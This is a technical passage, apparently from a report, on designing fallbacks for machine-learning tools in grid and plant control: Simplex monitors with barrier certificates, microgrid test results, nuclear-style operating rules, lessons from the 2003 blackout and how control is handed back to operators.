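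In their 2025 guidance, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies ask for a failsafe mechanism that returns any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They advise companies to describe in their safety and incident procedures how staff can bypass or replace the AI, and to agree with vendors when the operator may switch AI features off. They also suggest reverting to non-AI systems when the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety thresholds. That trigger would rarely work for the example model, because the control room rarely learns whether a "stable" label was right, so the model's fallback has to start when the inputs leave the domain. The agencies give no figures or deadlines, so each company must set its own.

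### Seven possible fallbacks

| Fallback | Suitable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the output | Staff can get the information elsewhere or do without it for a while | Other software reads a missing value as "no problem" |
| Hold the last setpoint | Conditions change slowly and the exit will probably be short | Load, wind or topology is changing |
| Use preset local settings | The link to the control centre has failed and the device can measure what it needs | Engineers calculated the settings for another topology, or many devices switch at once |
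| Revert to a conventional controller | Engineers have kept it tuned and it can still recover the system | Nobody has used it for years, or it never did this task well |
| Run the slower physical calculation | The inputs are sound and results arrive in time to act on them | The inputs are wrong, or the grid changes faster than the calculation runs |
| Widen safety margins | Nobody can calculate the true limit for the moment | No spare generation is available, or the new flows overload other lines |
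| Hand over to a person | There are minutes to spare, and the person has the right information and recent practice | The decision has to come within seconds |

Withholding the output can be unsafe, depending on how the receiving software handles a missing output. In the example, the control room simulates contingencies labelled "unstable". If the software skips contingencies without labels, withholding all 500 labels has the same effect as labelling every contingency "stable". The software must therefore treat a missing label as "unstable".

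A held setpoint becomes more wrong the longer the grid keeps moving. Suppose a learned controller sets the output of several power stations, and on a weekday morning load rises by 1,500 megawatts in an hour, or 25 megawatts a minute. If the software holds the last setpoints for ten minutes, generation ends up 250 megawatts short. The longest safe holding time is roughly

tolerable error / fastest expected rate of change

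If the reserves can cover an error of 100 megawatts, the time limit is four minutes. The company should calculate the limit from the fastest ramp of the year, because a limit based on the average ramp would be too long on mornings with faster ramps.

Preset local settings need no communication. A solar farm's inverter, the device that converts its output to alternating current, can follow a fixed rule for supporting the voltage using only its own measurements. The danger is that many devices can switch to their preset settings at the same time. If 5,000 batteries of 10 kilowatts each stop discharging in the same second because they have all lost the same signal, the grid loses 50 megawatts. A random delay of up to a few minutes in each battery would spread out the loss.

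A company will often use several fallbacks in sequence. It might hold a setpoint for one minute, then switch to a conventional controller, and call an operator if conditions stay outside the design domain. An operator who has only watched for months may be slow to understand the situation when taking control.

### The Simplex arrangement

The best-developed method for reverting to a conventional controller is Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the inventors of Simplex wanted to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. Simplex combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller with verified behaviour, and a monitor that selects which of the two is in control.

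The simple controller does not have to do everything the learned controller does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but they affect the equipment only while the monitor permits them.

The hard part is deciding when to switch. The monitor has to switch before the voltage crosses its limit, while the simple controller still has time to keep the system safe. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for calculating when the switch must happen.

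First, engineers define the unsafe states, such as any voltage more than 3 percent from its target. They then look for a function h(x) of the system's state *x* that is negative in every unsafe state. Under the simple controller, *h* must also satisfy

dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. The closer *h* gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If *h* is positive when the simple controller takes over, it therefore stays positive and the system stays safe. Such a function is called a barrier certificate. Finding one amounts to a proof that the simple controller can recover the system from any state in which *h* is positive.

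In each control period, the learned controller proposes an action *u*. The monitor predicts what *h* would be at the end of the period if it allowed that action:

ĥ(x, u) = h + η × dh/dt + (η²/2) × d²h/dt² + …

Here η is the length of the period. The series stops after a few terms, so the engineers calculate in advance the largest error λ(u) that this can cause. The monitor switches to the simple controller if

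ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

It also switches if, within one period, the state might leave the range for which the engineers calculated λ.

Suppose *h* is 0.020 and falling by 0.0128 per period, and the error λ is 0.001. The predicted value is 0.0072, or 0.0062 after subtracting the error, so the learned controller stays in control. One period later *h* is 0.0072 and the prediction is −0.0056, so the monitor switches to the fallback while *h* is still positive.

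Another way to decide is reachability analysis, which calculates every state the system could reach in the near future. Damare and colleagues consider this far more computationally demanding than evaluating their formula. That matters when the monitor has only a few thousandths of a second to decide.

### Tests on a simulated microgrid

Damare and colleagues tested their method on a microgrid, a small local grid that can run connected to the main grid or separately as an "island". They modelled its solar panels, diesel generator and battery on an industry-standard real-time simulator. A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar inverter. The backup was a droop controller, a common type that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to the power the inverter delivers. The control period was 3.2 milliseconds.

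The neural network was the better controller, as these averages over 100 runs show:

| Microgrid | Time to reach the target voltage: neural network / droop controller | Average deviation afterwards: neural network / droop controller |
|---|---|---|
| Solar only, connected to the main grid | 67.5 / 102.3 ms | 0.11 / 0.42 volts |
| Solar and diesel, islanded | 76.8 / 108.8 ms | 0.13 / 0.51 volts |
| Solar, diesel and battery, islanded | 81.1 / 115.7 ms | 0.15 / 0.58 volts |

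The monitor never switched during these runs, so the protection did not reduce performance.

To test whether the monitor switches too early, the researchers replaced the neural network with a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage towards the upper limit of 494.4 volts. On average, the monitor switched at 492.1 volts, after 127.4 control periods. Without a switch, the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2 periods, about nine milliseconds later. Switching this late avoids most unnecessary switches, but it leaves little room for a delay that the formula does not include. In the same study, a round trip over the network connection to the neural controller took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than a control period, so every action arrived one period late.

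The researchers also used an adversarial algorithm to search for states in which the neural network chooses a harmful action. From 100,000 starting states, the algorithm found 8, 6 and 5 such states for the three microgrids. The neural network broke the voltage limit in all 19 cases when it ran alone, but in none when it ran with the monitor and the backup. Random testing would probably have missed states this rare, which is a good reason to use a safeguard that works even if no one has found them.

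The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the mathematical model behind it. Under the droop controller, the model's voltages were within 0.21 percent of the simulator's, which is encouraging, but the simulator also only approximates a real microgrid. The method does not yet cover noise or a battery that switches between charging and discharging. The certificate also grew from 41 terms with one power source to 92 with three, so a certificate for a national grid is unlikely soon.

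The example model does not control anything, so there is no action to test against a barrier. The principle still applies, but on a scale of minutes instead of milliseconds. Suppose imports are 400 megawatts below the level at which the grid would become insecure, and they are rising by 25 megawatts a minute. The operators have 16 minutes. If simulations take 5 minutes and moving generation takes another 10, they can recover with one minute to spare. If the simulations take 10 minutes, there isn't enough time for both, so the operators have to start reducing imports before the results arrive.

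### Switching over and switching back

Two controllers rarely produce the same output at the same moment, so a careless switch between them can disturb the system. The *FVX110 User Manual* from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, describes the usual remedy. Bumpless transfer prevents a sudden change in the output when the control mode changes.

A simple conventional controller might calculate its output as K × e + I, where *e* is the gap between the target and the measurement, K is a fixed gain, and I is a running total of past gaps. At the moment of the switch, the software sets

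I = u₀ − K × e

where u₀ is the present output. If a valve is 62 percent open, K is 2 and *e* is 3, then I becomes 56, and the first output is again 62 percent. If I had stayed at 42 from the last time this controller ran, the valve would have jumped to 48 percent.

In a smooth transfer, the backup starts from the learned controller's last output. It should not do so if that output is the problem, for example if the learned controller has just opened the valve to 95 percent for no good reason. The company therefore needs a smooth transfer for routine exits, such as a temperature slightly out of range, and an immediate one when the output is dangerous.

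Repeated switching is another risk. If load hovers around 14 gigawatts, the upper limit of the example domain, the model could be switched in and out of service several times an hour, and staff would soon lose track of which labels to trust. The remedy is hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for leaving and returning. The model might leave service above 14 gigawatts and return only after load has stayed below 13.8 gigawatts for six cycles, or half an hour.

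Damare and colleagues build a similar delay into their rule. The neural network regains control only if

h ≥ m × η × |dh/dt|

so that *h* would probably stay positive for at least *m* more periods. There is also a similar condition on the range of the state. With *m* at 2, 3 and 4, the droop controller kept control of the first microgrid for an average of 7, 11 and 16 periods after an attack.

They can use a rough rule for the return, because the monitor will switch again in time if the neural network returns too early. Returning too early is riskier for the example model, because a monitor that detects only 90 percent of the runs outside the domain may miss the next one. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a robotics paper, permits a return only when the system is safe and stable. A grid company should also require that somebody knows why the model left its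 domain. If a breaker signal fails and then recovers on its own, every condition holds again, but the signal may fail again an hour later.

Comparing the model's labels with the fallback's simulations before switching back to the model can expose a badly wrong model, but it cannot show that the model meets its target. With 250 simulations a cycle, half an hour gives 1,500 comparisons. Only about 12 of them involve unstable cases, and these are mostly the same two contingencies repeated over six cycles.

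### Faults that disable the fallback too

A second controller helps only if the same fault does not affect both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant systems remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design errors, and that using different algorithms or sensors makes these problems less likely. In the microgrid tests, the neural network and the droop controller used different algorithms but received the same two current measurements. One faulty sensor could therefore give both controllers wrong input, and the safety proof does not cover that case.

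Gazos and colleagues describe a related weakness, the common-mode connection, in which one component serves several functions at once. The state estimator is an example, because the model, the domain monitor and the fallback simulation all start from its results. If the estimator has the wrong topology, the control room can withdraw the model and run 500 simulations, but all of them will be of the wrong grid. The company therefore has to choose the fallback according to the reason for the exit. Simulation is suitable when the topology is unfamiliar but correctly reported. If the data is in doubt, the operators need a fallback that doesn't depend on the estimator, such as lower limits on flows that they can read directly from meters.

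Computers and staff can also be common points of failure. A storm that pushes the model out of its domain also creates other work for the engineers and processors that the fallback needs. A test on a quiet day will not reveal this shortage, so the company should reserve some processors for the fallback alone.

### Learned control in two working plants

The most detailed public accounts of learned control in a plant come from Yokogawa and its customers. They describe a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The column belonged to the chemical company JSR, whose rubber business later became ENEOS Materials. Energy companies run similar equipment.

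Operators had to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes because conventional controllers could not keep the liquid level steady while making the most of waste heat. Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning model, which learns by trial and error, on a simulator of the plant. The companies then checked the model against past and live data. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that operators next spent six months reviewing the model's recommendations and entering the ones they accepted. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the model then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, or 840 hours, in January and February 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the model after almost a year of operation. It has now run for more than four years and uses about 40 percent less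 steam than manual control did.

Some of the system's limits are public. An early description by Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), from when the system only advised operators, says the model's output is restricted to a range that matches the equipment's safe operating specifications. In closed-loop use, the model works within rule-based limits, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations) stay active. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa user conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", Control Global reports. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff mention a band of 5 percent either side of the target level but do not explain what happens if the level leaves it.

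The fallback is to stop the AI and return the plant's control system to normal operation. Conventional control had never managed these two valves on its own, so operators presumably go back to adjusting them by hand. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement mentions planned responses to an AI malfunction but does not describe them. Operators were able to stop the AI, but some were unsure when they should. Staff recall that several telephoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not expected.

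The run also provides little evidence about how well the fallback works. Operators never took over manually in those 35 days, and Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, by a Yokogawa vice president, reports that the run ended with a scheduled maintenance shutdown. A long run without a takeover is good evidence for the model, but it doesn't test the return to manual control under pressure.

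At the second plant, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated AI agents control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with a liquid called amine. Yokogawa (2025) trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the control system so that the plant's existing safety functions would apply. Initial results show that the plant uses 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less electricity, but a detailed evaluation is still under way. The announcement gives no operating ranges, no conditions for switching the agents off and no description of the fallback. It also does not state whether operators can stop one agent while the others continue, which matters because the others learned to work alongside it.

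In both cases, safety depends mainly on protection installed before the AI. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) quotes another Yokogawa vice president as saying that the existing interlocks helped reassure the operators. Relying on existing protection is sound design and works well in a plant that can shut down. But interlocks, like control room alarms, react to dangerous values and not to unfamiliar conditions, so the model may run outside its domain for a long time before an interlock trips.

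Another project in FDMA's collection comes closer to a written domain. ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks planned a system that would control a plant directly. It was required to show the message "this is an unknown field" when operation left the range of the training data, and to limit how often it wrongly classified operation as inside that range. The description of the JSR column contains no comparable warning.

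### A model for the rule: nuclear technical specifications

Nuclear plants have long had written rules for what to do when a condition no longer holds. Each American plant has technical specifications attached to its operating licence. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, these keep the plant within the boundaries of its safety analysis. If the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications set that as the limit. An operational design domain similarly keeps a model within the conditions covered by its test evidence.

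For choosing a fallback, the most useful part of a reactor's specifications is the "limiting condition for operation". US federal regulations (eCFR) define it as the lowest functional capability or performance of equipment required for safe operation. When a reactor does not meet such a condition, the plant operator must shut it down or take a remedial action that the specifications permit. Each entry lists a condition, a required action and a completion time.

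Many of these conditions concern spare equipment. The NRC designed its standard specifications so that a plant can withstand any single failure, much like the N-1 rule on a grid. A plant that has lost one of two safety pumps is still safe, but it could not withstand losing the other, so the operators have a limited time to repair the pump or change how the plant runs.

A default rule also covers actions that the operators fail to complete and unforeseen situations. *Proposal to Revise LCO 3.0.3* (Murry, 2020) gives its wording, which requires the operators to start acting within 1 hour and bring the reactor to three successive shutdown states within 7, 13 and 37 hours. They do not have to diagnose the problem first.

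The deadlines come from judgements about risk, which engineers can revise. In one case before the NRC, plant owners proposed allowing up to 7 days, instead of 4 hours, to deal with a faulty containment isolation valve, which seals a pipe where it leaves the reactor building. They supported this with a risk calculation. A grid company can likewise set its own deadlines by deciding how much risk it will accept from time spent outside the domain.

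The final action in a nuclear specification is to shut down the reactor, but a grid company's rule has to end with a way of operating that the company can sustain. The company should also copy the surveillance requirements, which are the periodic tests that nuclear specifications require. Running the fallback for an hour every month would show whether the processors are available and whether anyone still knows the procedure.

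### The example model's fallback

The obvious fallback for the example model is the simulation that it replaces. A full simulation takes 30 seconds, but the software can stop a run as soon as the generators have clearly settled or clearly lost step. Suppose this brings the average down to 12 seconds, and the company reserves ten processors. All 500 contingencies then take

500 × 12 / 10 = 600 seconds

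or ten minutes, twice the five-minute cycle. Results are ten minutes old when a full pass ends, and twenty minutes old by the time the next pass replaces them. That is within NERC's limit of 30 minutes between assessments, but it may be too slow on a morning when imports are rising fast.

The company can instead simulate the 250 worst contingencies in each cycle, which takes exactly 300 seconds. An eleventh processor would leave some time to spare. Alternatively, the company can operate to wider margins, for example by importing 10 percent less than the usual limit, so that fewer contingencies are unstable.

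We can compare the options with the earlier risk formula, again assuming 2 unstable contingencies at a typical moment and 0.5 faults per element per year, and leaving out the protection behind the model. Suppose 2 percent of unstable contingencies are missing from the list of the 250 worst, and wider margins reduce the number of unstable contingencies from 2 to 0.2. The company has a target of one unforeseen loss of stability in a thousand years and allots a tenth of that risk to time outside the domain.

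| Arrangement outside the domain | Unstable contingencies that nobody notices | Events per year if it lasted all year | Hours per year within the allotted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the model, which misses half | 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Wider margins, no simulation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| Simulate the 250 worst | 0.04 | 0.02 | 44 |
| Both | 0.004 | 0.002 | 440 |

On these assumptions, screening is five times as effective as wider margins and costs much less. A wider margin costs 18,000 euros an hour if it replaces 300 megawatts of imports with local power that costs 60 euros more per megawatt-hour. But the example model is outside its domain for about 175 hours a year, so using screening alone would exceed the allotted risk.

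Twenty processors could simulate all 500 contingencies in every cycle, and the extra ten would probably cost less than a day of wider margins. A company that has a choice should buy them. It will still need the other arrangements, because simulations run longer on a stressed grid, where the generators take longer to settle. If the average simulation time rises to 18 seconds, twenty processors will take seven and a half minutes to simulate all 500.

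The weak point of screening is the ranking. The company has just withdrawn the model, so the ranking can't come from there, and yesterday's ranking may be wrong for today's topology. The fallback should therefore start by simulating all 500 contingencies and ranking them by the results. After that, it can simulate the 200 worst in every cycle and rotate through the other 300, 50 per cycle, so that each gets a new result every half hour.

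The company can now write the rule in the nuclear form:

| Limit that no longer holds | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Topology on the list; load of 8 to 14 gigawatts; wind and solar share of at most 60 percent | Withhold all labels, simulate all 500 contingencies, then the 200 worst and 50 others per cycle | Withhold at once; all 500 results within 15 minutes |
| Load × (1 − share) of at least 4 gigawatts | Withhold all labels, operate to wider margins, and replace some wind and solar output with conventional generators | Margins within 30 minutes; limit met again within 2 hours |
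| Measurements under 60 seconds old; state estimator converged | Withhold all labels and repair the data; until then, change nothing that would increase flows on the main lines | Withhold at once; data restored within 10 minutes |
| Relays and automatic load shedding in service | Withhold "stable" labels and simulate as in the first row | Withhold at once; all 500 results within 15 minutes |
| No out-of-distribution alarm | Simulate as in the first row and have an engineer look for the cause | Simulate from the next cycle; cause reviewed within one working day |
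| Any other problem, or a missed deadline | Operate to wider margins, using flows read directly from meters | Start within 5 minutes, finish within 30 |

The second row does not rely on simulation because the developers did not trust their simulations at such low inertia. The only good remedy there is to return the grid to conditions that engineers understand. In the third row, simulation would start from the same bad data as the model.

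Software should withhold the labels without waiting for human approval, because the risk table allows less than two hours a year of relying on them outside the domain. With 30 exits from the domain a year, that is under four minutes per exit, which is shorter than one cycle.

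## Handing control back to operators

Several of the fallbacks end with a person, and the last row of the example rule depends on one entirely. For this to work, an operator has to notice the alarm, understand the state of the grid, choose an action and carry it out before the grid gets into trouble:

notice + understand + choose + carry out ≤ time available

### The time budget for a takeover

In the earlier example, imports are 400 megawatts below the level at which the grid would become insecure and are rising by 25 megawatts a minute, so the operators have 16 minutes. That calculation counted only the simulations and the time needed to move generation. With ten processors for the fallback, a full budget might look like this:

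| Stage | Minutes | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | The alarm competes with others |
| Understand | 4 | Finding out what has changed and which data to trust |
| Choose | 7 | Waiting for the last of the 500 simulations, which started with the alarm, then comparing measures |
| Carry out | 10 | Calling power stations and waiting for their output to change |

The total is 22 minutes, six more than the operators have. A prepared instruction, such as a standing list of power stations to call, could cut the time needed to choose a response to one minute and bring the total to 16 minutes, which leaves no margin. Otherwise, when imports are rising by 25 megawatts a minute, the company has to keep them at least 22 × 25 = 550 megawatts below the limit. It should take the figures from timed exercises and plan for a slow crew, because about half of crews would take longer than the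 average.

Losing a tool lengthens the middle stages of a handover, when operators assess the situation and look for a solution. Koster's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), based partly on observations at the Dutch transmission operator TenneT, describes operators who have to search large amounts of data in separate systems when forecasts turn out wrong. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) reports that operators mostly explore solutions by hand and then check them in a simulation tool.

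Some actions are also too slow to be useful. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on a 2003 blackout, explains that cuts to scheduled power transfers between regions mostly take effect 30 to 60 minutes after operators order them. Operators can disconnect customers much faster, but only where they can open the breakers remotely.

### Which problems leave enough time

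An overloaded line heats up gradually. If T₀ is its present temperature, T₁ the temperature it would eventually reach and T₂ its limit, it reaches the limit after

t = τ × ln((T₁ − T₀) / (T₁ − T₂))

where τ describes how slowly the line heats up. Suppose τ is 15 minutes and the limit is 100 °C. A line at 60 °C that is heading for 120 °C reaches the limit after 15 × ln 3, or about 16 minutes. If it is heading for 180 °C, it takes 6 minutes.

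Frequency changes much faster. After a sudden loss of ΔP megawatts of generation, it begins to fall at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × E)

hertz per second, where f₀ is the normal frequency and E is the energy stored in the turning machines. On a 50-hertz grid with 25,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, the loss of 500 megawatts makes the frequency fall by 0.5 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would drop a full hertz in two seconds.

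Voltage may sag for many minutes as demand rises, then collapse within seconds once motors begin to stall.

| Problem | Typical time available | Can a person be the fallback? |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating line | Several minutes to half an hour | Yes, with a rehearsed procedure |
| Slow decline in voltage | Minutes | Only with an action prepared in advance |
| Voltage collapse | Seconds | No |
| Fall in frequency after a large loss | Seconds | No |
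| Generators losing step after a fault | Up to several seconds | No |

A person can still be the fallback for the example model, even though it predicts the problem in the last row. The operators act before any fault occurs, by cutting imports or moving generation, so they usually have minutes or hours.

Operators can therefore take over load forecasting, security screening and switching advice, three of the four functions compared earlier. They cannot take over from a fault detector that trips lines or from the microgrid's voltage controller. Operators at the distillation column in Yokkaichi can take over because they used to adjust its two valves only about every 15 minutes.

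### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, failures that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. None of the tools involved used machine learning, but the case is still relevant because two of them, an alarm system and a state estimator, stopped working without the operators knowing.

FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The Midwest ISO (MISO) oversaw the reliability of a wider region that included it. The task force gives this sequence, in local time:

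| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives a result with too large an error, because it has the wrong status for a disconnected line |
| 13:07 | An analyst has corrected this and completed a manual run, but forgets to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on and goes to lunch |
| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generating unit in northern Ohio shuts down |
| 14:02 | A line in a neighbouring region trips, and MISO's estimator does not receive the change |
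| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 14:40 | MISO's staff discover that the estimator is not running and restart it, but it finds no solution |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The server that runs FirstEnergy's alarms fails, then its backup. Both send automatic pages to the IT staff, who do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A 345-kilovolt FirstEnergy line touches a tree and trips. The grid can no longer withstand every single loss |
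| 15:08 | The IT staff restart the main server and believe they have solved the problem, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | A second 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:41 | A third line trips. MISO's contingency analysis works again |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells the IT staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 15:46 | Only disconnecting at least 1,500 megawatts of load might still prevent a blackout, and it may already be too late |
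| 16:06 | A fourth 345-kilovolt line trips and the cascade begins |

The grid was insecure from 15:05, and the last chance to save it had probably passed by 15:46. Nobody in FirstEnergy's control room reported that the computers were not working until 15:42, 37 minutes after the grid became insecure. The rules at the time allowed at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a secure state.

A stalled alarm system looks the same to operators as a working one with no alarms. AEP, a neighbouring utility, telephoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line between the two companies that had tripped and reconnected. Relying on outdated information, FirstEnergy's operator dismissed these correct reports and answered that they saw no problem because there had been no alarm. Chart recorders in the control room kept scrolling but drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and there is no sign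 that anyone noticed.

At MISO, the problem was an incorrect topology. At 15:09, an operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the estimator that the line that had tripped at 14:02 was in service. The engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to get a solution with the line in service, until the operator telephoned the neighbouring region and learned that it was out.

Better alarms might not have been enough. Overgrown trees caused the three line failures between 15:05 and 15:41, and FirstEnergy had not properly studied its grid's weaknesses. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also found that the operators rarely shared the clues they received. One of them worked across the hall from the others, they kept separate handwritten logs, and they had no systematic briefing at shift changes. They had learned routine work on the job but had never trained for emergencies on a simulator.

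### Rules on degraded tools

NERC's reliability standards were voluntary in 2003 but are now mandatory, and some address these failures directly. Besides the 30-minute rule on assessments and the quality checks described earlier, TOP-010 requires a monitor, which FirstEnergy lacked, to notify operators when the alarm processor itself has failed.

Another standard, TOP-001, requires a transmission operator to tell its reliability coordinator and other affected companies about planned outages of its monitoring and assessment tools, and about unplanned outages that last 30 minutes or more. Control-room staff must also have the authority to approve planned maintenance on these tools, so IT staff should not take one out of service without asking them.

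The European Union's guideline on transmission system operation classifies a grid as in an emergency state if essential tools, such as those for state estimation or security analysis, are unavailable for more than 30 minutes. This applies even if every flow and voltage is normal.

These rules do not mention learned models. A cautious operator would treat the withdrawal of a screening model as a tool outage unless the fallback does the same job. The example model leaves its domain 30 times a year for a total of about 175 hours, or nearly six hours per exit. Without an adequate fallback, a typical exit would far exceed the 30-minute limits.

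### How operators work with GridOptions

GridOptions at TenneT is one of the first AI-based tools to advise operators in a transmission control room. It checks for overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and proposes ways of switching substations to relieve them. Operators make every decision and carry out every action. The tool offers several strategies, with evidence for and against each, so operators have to compare them rather than accept or reject a single recommendation. *GridOptions Tool* reports that these strategies were significantly better than doing nothing and better than the strategies operators already knew. The strategies differ in complexity, so an operator can choose a simpler plan that brings less improvement.

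*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed everything without help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task, and the average score was 90 out of 100.

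The operators were more reserved about trust, which scored 69. They had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on AI, but positive about its potential to support their work.

Two other results look better than they are. Workload scored 0 out of 100, the best possible result, and usability scored 92. These scores come from only three operators, two of whom the researchers had chosen because they had done so well in the first test. Two of the five authors also work at TenneT.

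The main gap for a handover is that the test included no case in which the tool gave poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a high workload or a more stressful situation might change the results. Their study is good evidence that experienced operators can use the tool on an ordinary day, but it does not show whether they would notice a bad strategy during a storm or how they would manage if the tool stopped working.

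AI4REALNET, the European project behind the study, has prepared tests that could fill this gap. CORDIS describes an evaluation plan with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios in which software imitates failures and cyberattacks. The plan includes ways to measure operators' workload and trust, and the project's simulators now support tests with people. Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) show how the project combines an operator interface, a simulated grid, and an assistant with an alarm function. But in CORDIS's list of the project's publications, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the user evaluation with grid operators is the GridOptions study, and no title describes an experiment in which operators take over from a failing assistant.

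### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Operators who use a good tool for a long time may stop checking it and may lose the ability to work without it. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) summarises research from other fields which found that people who supervise algorithms often end up checking them only as a formality. It also reports that AI can improve people's results on familiar tasks but increase their failures near the limits of their expertise. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warns that with less human oversight, staff may understand less about what the AI's results mean for operations.

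Over-reliance is built into the example model's design, because operators never see most of the "stable" labels and so cannot question them. They are likely to lose their sense of which contingencies are dangerous on a given day, and they will need that sense when the model is withdrawn.

A wider domain makes the problem worse. If six crews share 30 exits a year, each crew takes over about five times a year, or once every ten weeks. If the company then extends the domain so that exits become 20 times rarer, each crew takes over about once every four years, probably in conditions even more unusual than before.

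The table lists the main remedies:

| Remedy | Intended effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show several options, with arguments for and against each | The operator has to compare them | In use at TenneT, but not tested with poor advice |
| Add deliberate friction, such as asking for the operator's own judgement first | The operator thinks before seeing the AI's answer | Some support from research outside energy |
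| Warn early when the AI has little confidence | The operator has time to study the problem | Only simulations, as in the attention-budget competition |
| Show operators patterns in their own decisions | They notice their own biases | A proposal |
| Practise on a simulator and work regular shifts without the tool | Skills stay fresh | Lack of training contributed to the 2003 blackout, but nobody has measured the benefit for AI tools in control rooms |

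The fourth remedy, "mirroring", comes from *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. The paper also suggests interfaces that require people to reflect or contribute, which is close to deliberate friction. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* points out a weakness in many such methods, which assume users know the limits of their own knowledge.

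The formal evidence for practice is weak for something so obviously sensible, but a company should not wait for a study before starting. For the example model, an operator could name the five most dangerous contingencies once per shift, before looking at any results. The software would then simulate these and the five that the model ranks as most dangerous. This takes a few minutes, keeps the operator's skill in use, and occasionally tests the model. Crews should also practise full takeovers on a simulator, sometimes with no alarm and only a telephone call to alert them.

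### What the handover message must contain

In 2003, MISO received signals showing that FirstEnergy's breakers had opened. To find out which line was affected, its operators had to look up each breaker separately, and they missed the alarms. A handover message should therefore name lines and limits in the terms that operators use, and it should answer four questions:

- Which limit of the domain has the grid crossed?
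- What did the model last do, and is that result still valid?
- Which data and tools can the operators still trust?
- How long do they have to act?

It should also say what the software has already started, so that nobody repeats it or waits for something that isn't happening. Here is a specimen for the example model, after a third line has tripped on a weekday morning:

In one example of a handover, operators receive a message at 08:05 that stability screening has been withdrawn. Three listed lines are out of service, including Ashby–Norton, which tripped at 08:02, and the screening model is valid for at most two. Operators should not use the model's last output, from 08:00, which labelled 488 contingencies "stable" and 12 "unstable". The import limit is also unreliable because it assumes that Ashby–Norton is in service. The meter readings, all under 25 seconds old, are still reliable, as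 are the state estimator, simulations, relays and load shedding. Imports are 650 MW below the old limit and rising by 25 MW a minute, so operators have at most 26 minutes to act and should start moving generation by 08:21 at the latest. A simulation of all 500 contingencies is already running, with results expected by 08:15. Operators should confirm the message and, if the results are incomplete at 08:20, use call list C to bring imports to 10 percent below the old limit.

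The time left to act is the least certain item in the message. The software calculates it from an import limit that no longer applies, and losing a third line has probably lowered the true limit, so the message includes the words "at most". It also gives the latest time to start moving generation, because an operator under pressure who reads "26 minutes" may forget that the move takes ten minutes.

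The message should go to every operator in the room, a shared log, the IT staff and the reliability coordinator. If nobody confirms it within a minute, the software should call the shift supervisor.

The company also has to plan for the alarm to fail. The model's software can send an "in service" signal in every five-minute cycle, and a separate computer can raise the alarm if the signal does not arrive. That computer should run different software. FirstEnergy's backup server failed 13 minutes after the main one because it had taken over the same stalled alarm program.

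## Keeping the domain valid as the grid changes

Engineers write and test a domain for the grid as it is in a given year, but the model keeps running while companies build lines, retire power stations and connect new customers. Operating points may shift within the stated ranges, so that the grid spends more time in conditions where the model performs poorly. The relation between inputs and outcomes may change, so that the same inputs require a different answer. The grid may also gain something that the domain's definition doesn't mention. The domain monitor can miss all of these changes because every listed condition may still hold.

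### Shifts within the stated ranges

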